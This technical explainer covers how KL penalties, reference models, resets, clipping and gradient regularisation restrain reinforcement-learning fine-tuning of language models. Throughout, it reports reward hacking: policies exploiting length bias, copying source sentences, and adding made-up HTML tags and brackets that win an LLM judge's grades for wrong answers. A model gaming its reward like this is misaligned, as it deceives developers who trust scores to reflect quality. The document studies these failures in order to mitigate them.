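# How reinforcement-learning fine-tuning keeps a language model close to high-scoring responses: KL penalties, reward thresholds and the choice of reference outputs

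## What "close to high-scoring responses" means in training

Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning is a late stage in training a language model. By the time it starts, the model has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), and in most recipes it has also been trained to imitate a set of example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. During reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer to a prompt, a scorer gives the answer a number, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. This process shapes much of how chat assistants respond, and much of how other models work through mathematics and code at length.

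Nothing in the training loop itself limits how far the model may change, so recipes add their own limits. Describing them requires a few terms. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the product of these probabilities along a response y is the probability of the whole response to a prompt x, written π(y|x). This distribution over responses is the *policy*. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that this setting is much simpler than classical reinforcement learning with a robot or a video game, because the prompts come from a fixed dataset, the whole response usually counts as one action, and a single score arrives at the end. That score is the *reward*, r(x, y). It may come from a reward model (a second network trained on human comparisons to predict which responses people prefer), a rule-based checker, or another language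 model acting as a judge. The *reference model*, ρ, is a frozen network, often a copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning, used as the baseline for measuring how far the policy has moved.

The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL(π ‖ ρ) = Σ π(y|x) · log [ π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ], summed over all responses y.

To compute the KL divergence, we sample responses from the policy, divide the policy's probability for each one by the reference model's, and average the natural logarithms of these ratios. The result is zero when the two models agree completely, and its unit is the nat. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a model to continue passages of fiction in a cheerful tone, aiming for a divergence of 10 nats. At that divergence, the policy makes its own continuations about 22,000 times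 more probable, in the geometric average, than the reference model does. Over a continuation of 24 tokens, this is a factor of roughly 1.5 per token.

This quantity isn't symmetric, although people often call it a distance. Averaged over the policy's own samples, as above, it is the *reverse* KL, which most recipes use as the penalty. It grows large when the policy assigns high probability to responses that are improbable under the reference model. The *forward* KL averages over the reference model's samples instead, and grows large when the policy assigns very low probability to responses that are likely under the reference model.

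Training teams have three ways to keep a policy within bounds. A distance penalty lowers the reward by an amount that depends on how far the policy has moved from the reference model. With a score cut-off, the team draws several responses to each prompt, discards those that score too low, and trains on the rest. A team can also choose texts as *reference outputs*, such as a human-written summary or an answer from an earlier model, and score each new response by comparison with them. A reference output is one piece of text, whereas a reference model is a whole distribution over responses. Training recipes freely combine these methods. The distance penalty has the simplest mathematics, and it gives the phrase "close to high-scoring responses" an exact meaning.

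### Why not simply maximise the score

A reward model is trained on a narrow range of text, and its scores can be trusted only near that range. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) tested how far a policy can be optimised against a reward model before its outputs get worse. They trained a series of policies to summarise Reddit posts, using KL penalties of different strengths and an early version of a reward model fitted to human comparisons between summaries. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with those written by the original posters. The summaries improved under light optimisation. Under heavier optimisation, the labellers' preferences diverged from the reward model's predictions, and eventually the two became anti-correlated, so that higher scores went with worse summaries.

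It therefore helps to distinguish the *proxy reward*, the score used in training, from the *true reward*, the quality that the score stands for. *Reward hacking* occurs when the proxy reward rises while the true reward stalls or falls. Lambert distinguishes this from ordinary overfitting, in which a model scores well on its training examples but badly on new ones. In reward hacking, the policy's score improves on new prompts too, but the score is a flawed measure of quality. Sometimes the flaw can be identified. For example, the larger reward model of Stiennon and colleagues was biased towards longer summaries. When a labeller's edit improved a summary and made it shorter, the reward model preferred the improved version 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for human evaluators. A policy trained to raise its score can exploit such a bias.

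Staying close helps with text that the reward model wasn't trained on, but it does much less to correct for misguided labels. Ziegler and colleagues also trained summarisers, using a KL penalty and 60,000 human labels. The models copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles. Labellers preferred these summaries to the human-written ones in 96% and 84% of cases, respectively. The researchers took this preference as a warning, because copying is easy to check for and labellers who mainly checked for it could work quickly.

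The model also has abilities worth keeping, such as writing grammatical prose and staying on topic, that a reward for cheerfulness doesn't measure. Ziegler and colleagues designed their fiction task with this in mind. The labellers judged only style, and the KL penalty was meant to keep the text coherent. An older experiment shows how a model can lose what it has learned. In *Sequence Tutor* (2016), Jaques, Gu and colleagues took a small network that had learned melodies from 30,000 songs and trained it further on hand-written rules of music theory (stay in key, resolve leaps, don't repeat a note too often). As a control, they trained one version on the rules alone. By the end, the original network gave that version's notes an average log-probability of −3.65, or a probability of about 0.026, as expected from random choice among the 38 possible actions, so the version had kept little of what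 it learned from the songs. The versions that also used the original network's probabilities stayed measurably closer to the songs, and they almost entirely lost the original network's habit of repeating notes, which had affected 63% of its notes.

At a larger scale, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, reported an "alignment tax" on InstructGPT, the models that OpenAI made by tuning GPT-3 on human feedback. Reinforcement learning made them worse than GPT-3 at some public tests of reading comprehension, commonsense completion and French-to-English translation, even though training already included a per-token KL penalty measured from the supervised model, as *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes. Mixing in training updates on the original pretraining text greatly reduced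 these declines. A plausible explanation is that the penalty is averaged over the training prompts, so it only indirectly limits changes on tasks that those prompts leave out.

The two reasons don't always matter equally. A program that compares a final answer with the known solution is as accurate on strange responses as on familiar ones, so an unreliable score is less of a concern, at least for the part of the response that the program checks. Training can still damage the model's existing abilities, whatever the source of the reward. Ziegler et al. and Stiennon et al. say the penalty also helps keep the policy's outputs varied.

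### The penalised objective and its optimum

The standard objective, for a given prompt, is the expected reward minus β times the reverse KL:

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ ρ), with y sampled from π.

The coefficient β sets the price of movement. A large β keeps the policy near the reference model and a small one lets it chase reward. Because the KL divergence is itself an average over the policy's own responses, both terms fit inside one average:

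J(π) = E[ r(x, y) − β · log ( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ) ].

So the training code can charge each response separately, subtracting β times its log-ratio from its reward, and this is the form that Ziegler and colleagues and Stiennon and colleagues both used. (How to estimate the penalty, and where in the code to put it, turns out to matter a good deal.)

Which policy maximises J? The answer takes a few lines of algebra. Pull out a factor of −β and gather everything under one logarithm:

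J(π) = −β · E[ log ( π(y|x) / ( ρ(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) ) ) ].

This is nearly a KL divergence. The only obstacle is that the weights ρ · exp(r/β) don't sum to one, so call their sum Z and divide by it:

p(y|x) = ρ(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z.

Now p is a proper probability distribution, and the objective becomes

J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ p).

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions coincide. The unique best policy is therefore p, and the maximum value is β · log Z. For this to hold, the reference model must give every response a nonzero probability, and the rewards must have an upper bound so that Z stays finite (Dymetman, 2026, *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*).

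We call p the *target distribution*. The last equation holds for every policy, including those that don't match p. This matters because a real network can't represent every distribution. Among those it can represent, the one with the highest penalised reward is exactly the one with the smallest reverse KL to p. Training with a KL penalty is therefore an attempt to match a distribution that favours high-scoring responses in proportion to their probability under the reference model. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) restates the same result in statistical terms, with the reference model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence and the target as the posterior.

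Much of the target's behaviour follows from comparing two responses, y₁ and y₂, to the same prompt:

p(y₁)/p(y₂) = [ ρ(y₁)/ρ(y₂) ] · exp( (r₁ − r₂)/β ).

The training target depends only on differences between rewards, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it. For example, Stiennon and colleagues shifted their reward scale so that the human-written summaries averaged zero, and this shift by itself left the target unchanged. Multiplying all rewards by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten, so a value of β means little unless the reader knows the scale of the rewards.

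The formula also shows that the penalty hardly discourages a way of gaming the score if the reference model already assigns it a fairly high probability. Jaques and colleagues saw a similar problem when they applied their method to strings that encode drug-like molecules. The model earned reward by writing a single nitrogen symbol or a long run of carbons, so they had to add penalties by hand. Even then, it tended to produce simple, carbon-heavy molecules, partly because carbon was already very likely under the original network. The share of strings that were valid molecules rose from 30.3% to 35.8%, but the average score for drug-likeness fell from 0.678 to 0.417.

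Ziegler and colleagues tested how close training comes to the target, using a reward they could compute exactly, a classifier's estimate that a text was positive. They drew many continuations from the reference model, reweighted them by exp(r/β) to approximate the target, and compared the approximation's reward with that of trained policies at the same KL divergence. A significant gap remained after two million training episodes, the number in their main experiments, but longer training closed most of it. The comparison was unreliable at large divergences, because the responses that dominate the target are then too rare in samples from the reference model.

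### Four responses under a KL penalty

In a small example, a prompt has only four possible responses. The reference model gives A, B, C and D the probabilities 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and their rewards are 0, 1, 2 and 2. With β = 1, each response's weight is its probability multiplied by e raised to its reward. The weights are 0.500, 0.815, 1.108 and 0.369. Their sum, Z, is 2.793, and dividing each weight by Z gives the target distribution. For smaller values of β, the calculation is the same except that each reward is first divided by β.

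| | A | B | C | D | Expected reward | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | | |
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Target, β = 1 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 1.35 | 0.32 |
| Target, β = 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.027 | 0.729 | 0.243 | 1.97 | 1.47 |
| Limit as β → 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 2.00 | ln 5 = 1.61 |

The target in the β = 1 row has a higher penalised score than a policy that always answers C. That policy gets the full reward of 2 but is ln(1/0.15) = 1.90 nats from the reference model, so its penalised score is only 0.10. The unchanged reference model scores 0.70, and the target scores 1.35 − 0.32 = 1.03. At the target, every response has the same penalised reward, so shifting probability from one response to another cannot improve the total. For example, A has a reward of 0 but gains 1.03 because it has become less probable,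 while C has a reward of 2 but loses 0.97 because it has become more probable.

Each step down the table adds less expected reward per nat of KL divergence. Moving from the reference model to the β = 1 target raises the expected reward by 0.65 and the divergence by 0.32 nats. Continuing to β = 0.25 adds another 0.62 of reward and 1.15 nats, and the last step to the limit adds 0.03 of reward and 0.14 nats.

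C is three times as probable as D in every row because the two have equal rewards, so the penalised optimum multiplies both by the same factor, whatever β is. In the limit, A and B have probability zero, and C and D keep the 3:1 ratio they have in the reference model. When every reward is 0 or 1, Dymetman calls this limit the filtered model, meaning the reference model with its incorrect responses removed. Sampling from the reference model and keeping only responses that score 2 gives the same probabilities, 0.75 for C and 0.25 for D. The resulting distribution has infinite forward KL, though, because it assigns probability zero to responses that made up 80% of the reference model's output.

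Setting β to exactly zero is different from letting it shrink towards zero. Without any penalty, always answering C, always answering D and every mixture of the two receive the same reward of 2.00, so the objective does not favour any of them. The constant ratio also may not hold for a trained network, which only approximates the target. Dymetman argues that, as β falls, a network unable to represent the filtered model will tend to concentrate on a few correct responses and lose diversity.

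The same numbers also illustrate reward hacking. Suppose the reward model is wrong about C, which is actually worth 0. The proxy reward still rises down the rows (0.70, 1.35, 1.97, 2.00), but the true reward is 0.40, 0.56, 0.51, 0.50. It rises at first because probability also shifts from A to D, then falls as C comes to dominate. A moderate penalty would have done better than a weak one, but nobody could have known this from the proxy reward alone.

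### From melodies to verifiable rewards

The idea predates large language models and comes from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximises reward while departing as little as possible from a prior policy. Jaques and colleagues applied it to sequence generation, using a frozen copy of the pretrained network as the prior. Their objective divides the reward by a constant c and subtracts the KL divergence; multiplying it by c gives the objective above, with c in place of β. Ziegler and colleagues, at OpenAI, explicitly followed them. They tuned a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 with a reward model trained on people's choices among four continuations. With 5,000 such choices, the tuned model's continuations won 88% of comparisons with the original model's for cheerful text and 86% for vivid description. Stiennon and colleagues used models in the style of GPT-3, with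 the supervised summariser as the reference model. Their 1.3-billion-parameter policy won 61% of comparisons with the human-written summaries, while a supervised model ten times its size won 43%. Ouyang and colleagues then extended the method to general instructions. They fine-tuned a model on demonstrations, trained a reward model on rankings, and then applied reinforcement learning against that reward model. Labellers preferred the outputs of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. OpenAI said that it trained ChatGPT by the same methods, with slight differences in how it collected the data.

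Since then much of the effort has gone into *verifiable rewards*, which come from a programmatic check such as a matching final answer or a passing test. Lambert traces the change through Tülu 3 and DeepSeek R1. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, ended with a small run of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on about 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek R1, from 2025, made reinforcement learning on reasoning problems the centre of the process. Its recipe also selected responses by score partway through, to build a set of some 800,000 examples for a further round of supervised training. By 2026 several developers were training separate specialist models with reinforcement learning and then distilling them into one. According to Lambert, a KL penalty to a reference model is still the most common restraint where the reward comes from human preferences. There is less agreement about using it with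 verifiable rewards, and Dymetman cites two papers from 2025 that argue for dropping the penalty because it holds back models that need to reason at length.

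## Choosing the reference model, and updating or dropping it

The target distribution reweights the reference model by reward alone, so anything the reward doesn't measure, such as fluency or the balance between equally good answers, comes from the reference model. A team can use the supervised fine-tuned model, the pretrained base model, a copy of the policy refreshed during training, an average of past weights, a teacher model, or no reference.

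### The fine-tuned model or the base model

The reference model is usually the supervised fine-tuned model, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory. Reinforcement learning normally starts from this model, so the penalty starts at zero and then keeps the policy close to the format and manner it learned from example answers. Staying near the fine-tuned model also helps keep a learned reward model accurate, since teams often train the reward model on comparisons between the fine-tuned model's own responses, as Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) explain in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

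Keeping a reference model takes a moderate amount of extra memory and compute. A frozen network needs memory only for its weights, about 14 GB for 7 billion parameters in 16-bit format, while the policy also needs room for gradients and the optimiser's running averages. The reference model runs once over each sampled response to compute its probability, which takes much less time than generating the response. The extra copy can still be too large for small hardware. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) trained a model for science and mathematics problems on two H100 GPUs and dropped the reference model because it didn't fit in memory alongside the policy.

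A fine-tuned reference model fails when it is very unlikely to produce the good answers. If it gives a response zero probability, no policy with a finite penalty can produce that response. Real networks rarely assign zero probability, but the penalty is still large. Suppose the reference model produces a certain solution once in a million samples, and training would raise this to one in two. The log-ratio is then ln(500,000), or 13.1 nats, so at β = 0.05 the penalty subtracts 0.66 from the solution's reward every time it appears.

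A base model is a less narrow reference than a fine-tuned one. Measuring from it preserves the variety of the pretraining text and uses the same memory and compute, but doesn't protect habits that only fine-tuning would have taught. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning directly from its base model. The researchers skipped supervised fine-tuning because they suspected that human-written reasoning would limit what the model could discover. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of conversational examples and later added a reward for keeping to one language.

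The starting model and the reference model should normally match. If a team starts from the fine-tuned model but measures divergence from the base model, the divergence is already positive at the first step, and the penalty pulls the policy back towards its state before fine-tuning.

### Replacing the reference during a run

With a fixed reference model, training has an end point, the target distribution. As the policy approaches it, the penalty cancels more and more of the reward signal. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) gives this as the reason training with verifiable rewards stalls after a few hundred steps. The survey's remedy comes from ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), a 2025 method from NVIDIA.

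The remedy is a *reference reset*, in which the team copies the policy's current weights into the reference model. The two networks are then identical, so the divergence is zero and the reward alone drives the next updates. The penalty grows again as the policy moves away from the new reference.

Each reset also moves the target. If the first round reaches its optimum, the policy is proportional to ρ · exp(r/β). The second round takes this policy as its reference and multiplies it by exp(r/β) once more, which gives ρ · exp(2r/β). After k rounds the result is

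π_k(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x) · exp( k · r(x, y)/β ).

This is the target of a single run with the original reference and a coefficient of β/k, as Ackermann and colleagues show. The four responses from the earlier example, with β = 1 and a reset after every round, illustrate the effect:

| Round | Expected reward | KL from the current reference (nats) | KL from the original model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.35 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
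| 2 | 1.76 | 0.18 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 1.92 | 0.06 | 1.29 |
| 4 | 1.97 | 0.02 | 1.47 |

The fourth round ends exactly at the β = 0.25 target. The penalty measures a smaller divergence each round, while the total divergence from the starting model keeps growing. The per-round divergences sum to only 0.59 nats, but the total is 1.47 nats, because KL divergences don't add across rounds. Someone who looked only at the logged penalty would conclude that the policy had barely moved.

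With a fixed reference, a single penalty does bound the total. A policy that beats the reference model on the penalised objective must satisfy

KL(π ‖ ρ) < (gain in expected reward) / β,

since otherwise the penalty would exceed the gain. After k rounds that each reach their optimum, the ceiling is k times as high, and it keeps rising with every reset. Real networks have a further problem. The exact optimum changes probabilities only according to reward, but a trained network also changes in accidental ways, for instance by getting worse at a language that the training prompts never use. A fixed reference exerts some pull against such changes where they show up in the sampled responses. A reset makes them part of the new baseline, and the penalty no longer counts them.

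### Resets in practice

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps with a KL coefficient of 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, giving 26 stretches. If each stretch had reached its optimum, the result would match a run with a fixed reference and a coefficient of 0.001/26, or about 0.00004. Stretches of 400 steps may well be too short for that, so the figure is only a rough guide to how weakly the penalty held the final policy to the base model. Over the run, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The first reinforcement-learning stage of R1 used the same interval and coefficient.

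In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) reset the reference model when validation scores fell or levelled off. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned long reasoning from R1's outputs, using a KL coefficient of 0.0001. When they extended the first of their eight runs without a reset, scores on Codeforces programming problems dropped sharply. After a reset, with the other settings unchanged, the scores continued to improve. The final model beat the starting one by 14.7% on mathematics, 13.9% on coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles.

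These results don't isolate the effect of the new reference. Every reset also cleared the optimiser's running averages, which alone can steady an unstable run. Between runs, the researchers added training data, penalised responses that failed to end properly, and changed the number of samples per prompt.

Ackermann and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison. They trained Pythia and Qwen 2.5 models to summarise Reddit posts. A large "gold" reward model stood in for human judgement. It labelled the comparisons used to train a smaller proxy reward model and also evaluated the final summaries, so the researchers could measure proxy and true reward separately. They reset the reference model every 200 steps. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which each model's summaries beat the dataset's reference summaries.

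| | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 17.8 | 25.6 | 16.4 | 28.1 |
| Fixed reference | 62.2 | 68.5 | 54.1 | 82.5 |
| Reference resets | 78.1 | 76.4 | 70.2 | 82.0 |

Resets helped a great deal in three of the four cases and made no real difference in the fourth. For Pythia 1B, no fixed β matched the resets, which suggests that they do more than loosen the penalty. The researchers also tried keeping the original reference and lowering the coefficient to β/i in the i-th stretch of training, which gives each stretch the same theoretical optimum as a reset would. This schedule clearly beat a constant β but fell short of the resets. In another comparison, they set β to 0.06 without resets and 0.3 with them, so that the two optima should coincide after five rounds. At step 1,200 the proxy rewards were similar, but the gold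 reward was much higher with resets.

So the path of training matters as well as its end point. After each reset, the gradient of the expected reward first grew, then shrank once the reward had levelled off, and the reward model's errors on the policy's own summaries shrank with it. Ackermann and colleagues infer that training for longer between resets lets the policy settle in a flat region, where small changes to its weights hardly affect the score, and that reward models are more accurate there than on sharp peaks. The next round then starts where the reward model is more accurate. This explanation suggests resetting only well after the reward has stopped rising. Longer stretches between resets did generally give better results, though the researchers found that 400 steps per reset took too much compute.

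The benefit of resetting the reference model may depend on the training method. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. Resetting its reference changed win rates by less than two percentage points in either direction, which fits the explanation, since DPO has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit.

### An average of past weights

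Instead of jumping to a new reference, a team can let the reference follow the policy gradually. After each step it updates an average φ̄ of the policy's weights φ:

φ̄ ← α · φ̄ + (1 − α) · φ, with α slightly below 1.

At α = 0.995, the average mostly reflects the last 200 steps. As a reference, it would preserve recent behaviour and smooth out the noise of single updates. It takes as much memory as a frozen copy, and updating it takes little compute. Like resets, it puts no fixed limit on the policy's total distance from the original model. If the policy slides into reward hacking over several hundred steps, the average follows.

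Elastic Reset, a 2023 method that Ackermann and colleagues describe, uses the average differently. At regular intervals, the averaged weights replace the policy's weights, and the average restarts from the original model. Each reset moves the policy back to weights that the original model still partly influences. This limits drift more than moving the reference forward does, but it discards some of what the policy learned in the latest steps.

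### A teacher as the reference

The reference can also be a model that is better than the policy at the task. In *on-policy distillation*, the policy generates a response, and the better model, called the teacher, computes the probability of each token in it. Training then raises the policy's probability of the tokens whose probability is higher under the teacher than under the policy, and lowers it for the others.

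*GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, gives a worked case. The team trained GLM-5 in successive stages for reasoning, for agentic tasks such as software engineering, and for general conversation, and warned that each stage can erode what earlier ones taught. In a last stage, the final checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from earlier stages served as teachers, each on prompts from its own training set. The usual reward signal gave way to a score for each token:

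A = log [ π_teacher(token | text so far) / π(token | text so far) ].

The average of this score over tokens sampled from the policy is the negative reverse KL from the policy to the teacher. The objective is therefore the usual KL-penalized one with the reward removed and the teacher in place of ρ, and it is maximized when the policy matches the teacher.

This setup can restore lost skills, which a penalty measured from a single starting model can't do if that model never had them. It also needs fewer samples. GLM-5's reasoning stage drew 32 responses to each prompt to compare their rewards, while the distillation stage drew only one, because the teacher scores every token directly. However, someone has to train and run the teachers. Without a separate reward, nothing trains the policy to surpass its teacher, and the policy also learns the teacher's mistakes. The teacher's scores are least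 useful when the policy's text differs greatly from anything the teacher would write. GLM-5's teachers were earlier versions of the same model, which should make such large differences less likely.

*GLM-4.5* (2025) carried gains from one round of reinforcement learning to the next without a KL penalty. After a round on agentic tasks, the team fine-tuned a fresh starting model on the trained model's responses and resumed reinforcement learning from there.

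### Training without a reference

Many recent recipes for reasoning models set β to zero, which removes the KL penalty. An influential example is *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University. It modifies GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used algorithm that samples a group of responses to each prompt and rewards each one according to how far its score is above or below the group's average. *DAPO* argues that the penalty is unnecessary because a model learning to reason at length will move far from its starting point anyway. This argument is weak, because a large movement may include harmful changes along with useful ones. The experiments don't settle the question either. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 30% with plain GRPO to 50% with the full recipe, but the paper credits the gain step by step to five other changes and reports no run that isolates the effect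 of removing the penalty.

Later reports give different reasons for dropping the KL term, or none. The GLM-4.5 team left it out of its reasoning stage without comment. The Allen Institute for AI, in *Olmo 3* (2025), removed it to allow less restricted updates and reported no over-optimisation or instability as a result. Zhipu AI dropped it from GLM-5's reasoning stage "to accelerate RL improvement". The *Yuan3.0 Flash* (2026) team left it out because they built on DAPO, which omits it, and the Aryabhata 2 team dropped it because they ran out of memory. But Kimi K2, another large Chinese model, kept the penalty, according to Ackermann and colleagues.

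Dropping the reference model saves the memory it occupies and one pass over each response. It also removes the end point that resets are meant to postpone. But Dymetman points out that at β = 0 the objective no longer includes the base model, so nothing in it prevents *catastrophic forgetting*, the loss of earlier abilities during later training. GLM-5 was trained without the penalty during its reasoning stage so that it would learn faster, and a later distillation stage pulled the policy back towards earlier checkpoints.

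### Why clipping doesn't replace a reference

Recipes without a KL penalty usually keep another safeguard, clipping, which comes from the older algorithm proximal policy optimisation (PPO). For each token in a sampled response, the training code divides the token's probability under the current weights by its probability under the policy that generated the sample. With the common setting ε = 0.2, a token that training is making more likely stops contributing to the gradient once this ratio exceeds 1.2, and a token that training is making less likely stops contributing once the ratio falls below 0.8.

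Clipping therefore limits how far the policy moves from the one that produced the samples, but not how far it moves from the starting model. In DAPO's example, a token with a probability of 1% can rise to 1.2% before the clip takes effect. But the next batch comes from the updated policy, so the next increase is measured from 1.2%. The token could go from 1% to near certainty in about 26 batches without exceeding the limit. DAPO raised the upper limit on the probability ratio from 1.2 to 1.28, which shortens this to about 19 batches.

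Even within one batch, clipping does not strictly limit how much a token's probability can change. It removes the token's own contribution to the gradient, but updates from other tokens change the same weights and can still move its probability past the limit. In fully on-policy training, where each batch is used for only one update, the ratio is exactly 1 when the gradient is computed, so clipping has no effect. Teams also choose very different limits. DeepSeek set ε to 10 in R1's first stage, which lets a token become eleven times as probable, because lower values removed the gradients of too many tokens.

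A reference penalty doesn't replace clipping either. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) reports experiments on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Training without the ratio or clipping collapsed within about 120 to 180 steps. In a separate, fully on-policy run with a KL coefficient of 0.001, the reward crashed to zero around step 900. The paper's explanation is that the penalty restrains the average deviation from the reference, but a single update from a very sensitive sample can cause a collapse. The researchers tried only one coefficient in that run, so a stronger penalty might have prevented the crash. The Yuan3.0 Flash team also treated instability as a problem of step size. After seeing abnormally large ratios between new and old policies, it added another clip rather than bringing back the reference.

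### Gradient regularisation as a substitute

If resets work because they lead to flat regions, a training algorithm could aim for such regions directly. Ackermann and colleagues do so by replacing the KL penalty with a penalty on the steepness of the expected reward:

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − γ · ‖∇E[ r(x, y) ]‖²,

where the gradient is taken with respect to the policy's weights and γ sets the strength. The code computes the gradient on a batch, shifts the weights slightly along it, and computes the gradient again on the same responses. The difference between the two gradients shows how quickly the slope is changing, and the code uses it to correct the update. This requires no reference model. In one experiment it lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which hardly mattered next to the 7.4 seconds spent generating responses.

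The researchers first tested this method on general instructions, using GPT-4.1 Nano to supply the preferences and judge the results. For a Qwen 2.5 model with 3 billion parameters, the win rate against reference responses was 59.2% with gradient regularisation, 52.8% with a KL penalty, 49.2% with resets and 44.2% with no restraint. Gradient regularisation also came first at 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, by smaller margins. Resets no longer had a clear advantage over a fixed reference, so their large gains in summarisation may not carry over to other tasks. When the researchers repeated the whole pipeline with new reward models for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, resets did best only where the reward model was most accurate.

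A second experiment helps show when a penalty is useful. The team trained models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using two sources of reward. One was a rule that compared the final answer with the solution. The other was a small language model that saw the correct solution and graded the response from 1 to 5. The table shows the percentage of test problems each model solved after training.

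| | Rule, 0.5B | Rule, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No restraint | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

When a rule graded the answers, the KL penalty brought no benefit and lowered the smaller model's score by about eight percentage points. When a judge graded them, the larger model trained without any restraint ended up far worse than it had started. Unrestrained models learned to add unnecessary brackets and made-up HTML tags, which earned high grades from the judge for wrong answers. A KL penalty prevented most of that damage.

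Gradient regularisation did best in every column, but the comparison has limits. The largest model in these experiments had 3 billion parameters. For the mathematics tasks, the researchers took β = 0.05 from their earlier experiments without tuning it, and the regularised runs benefited from a higher learning rate. Their theory assumes continuous actions, which text doesn't have, and they acknowledge that the method could also lead a policy to a flat region where the reward is wrong. The method also doesn't measure distance from any earlier model, so it doesn't directly protect abilities that the reward doesn't measure.

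### When to keep the penalty

The case for dropping the reference is strongest when a program can check answers accurately and the run is long. In those conditions, the penalty has little reward hacking to prevent, and it limits the large changes that training is meant to produce. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) objects to the penalty more generally, calling it a "last-resort hedge" because a policy that maximises a flawed reward near the reference model is still maximising a flawed reward. The paper recommends improving the reward. This is sound advice where a team can follow it, but teams usually find the flaws in a learned reward by watching a policy exploit them, and the penalty is useful until then.

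A KL penalty can still be useful when a program checks the responses. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) cites the Tülu 3 team's finding that reward hacking occurred even with verifiable constraints when the penalty was weak. For example, a program that tests whether a response has three paragraphs counts them accurately but doesn't check their content. Liu and colleagues observe that arguments for removing the penalty often concern runs that begin from a base model. Their own runs began from a model that could already reason coherently, and they found that a small penalty kept training stable and the outputs varied. Instability can also favour keeping some restraint in asynchronous training, where samples come from an outdated policy.

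The evidence supports keeping a reference model when rewards come from a learned reward model or a language-model judge, unless a team has tested a substitute on its own task. Even with a reference model, a weak penalty may not be enough to prevent reward hacking. R1's second stage kept most of the first stage's settings and combined rule-based rewards with learned ones. DeepSeek used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because it had found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

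## Setting the strength of the KL penalty

The coefficient β sets how much expected reward a policy must gain to justify one more nat of divergence from the reference model. A team can keep β fixed, let a controller adjust it during the run, lower it on a schedule, or limit the divergence directly. In theory, a penalty and a limit lead to the same family of target distributions, but choosing β requires knowing roughly the scale of the rewards, while choosing a limit requires an idea of how far the policy can move before its scores become unreliable.

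### Fixed values, controllers and schedules

A fixed β is the simplest choice. The policy moves away from the reference model until another nat of divergence would add less than β to the reward. The team can find that point only by running the training, but the earlier bound on the divergence, the gain in reward divided by β, gives a rough ceiling beforehand. If rewards run from 0 to 1, this ceiling is 10 nats at β = 0.1. At β = 0.001 it is 1,000 nats, which hardly restricts the policy.

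Ziegler and colleagues chose a divergence instead and let the training code find β. After each batch, the code compared the measured KL with the target and changed β in proportion to the relative error:

e = (KL − KL_target) / KL_target, clipped to the range from −0.2 to 0.2

β ← β · (1 + 0.1 · e)

With a target of 10 nats, a measurement of 11 raises β by 1%. A measurement of 12 or 30 raises it by 2%, the most the clip allows, so doubling β takes at least 35 batches. This slow response keeps β from fluctuating with the noise in single batches, but a policy that drifts quickly can move far from the reference before β rises enough to restrain it.

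A KL target can also push the policy away from the reference model. If the target is 10 nats and the policy settles at 4, the controller lowers β until the policy moves further out. This is sensible if 10 nats is a good target, but if the policy has already found the real improvements at 4 nats, the remaining 6 may come from exploiting flaws in the score.

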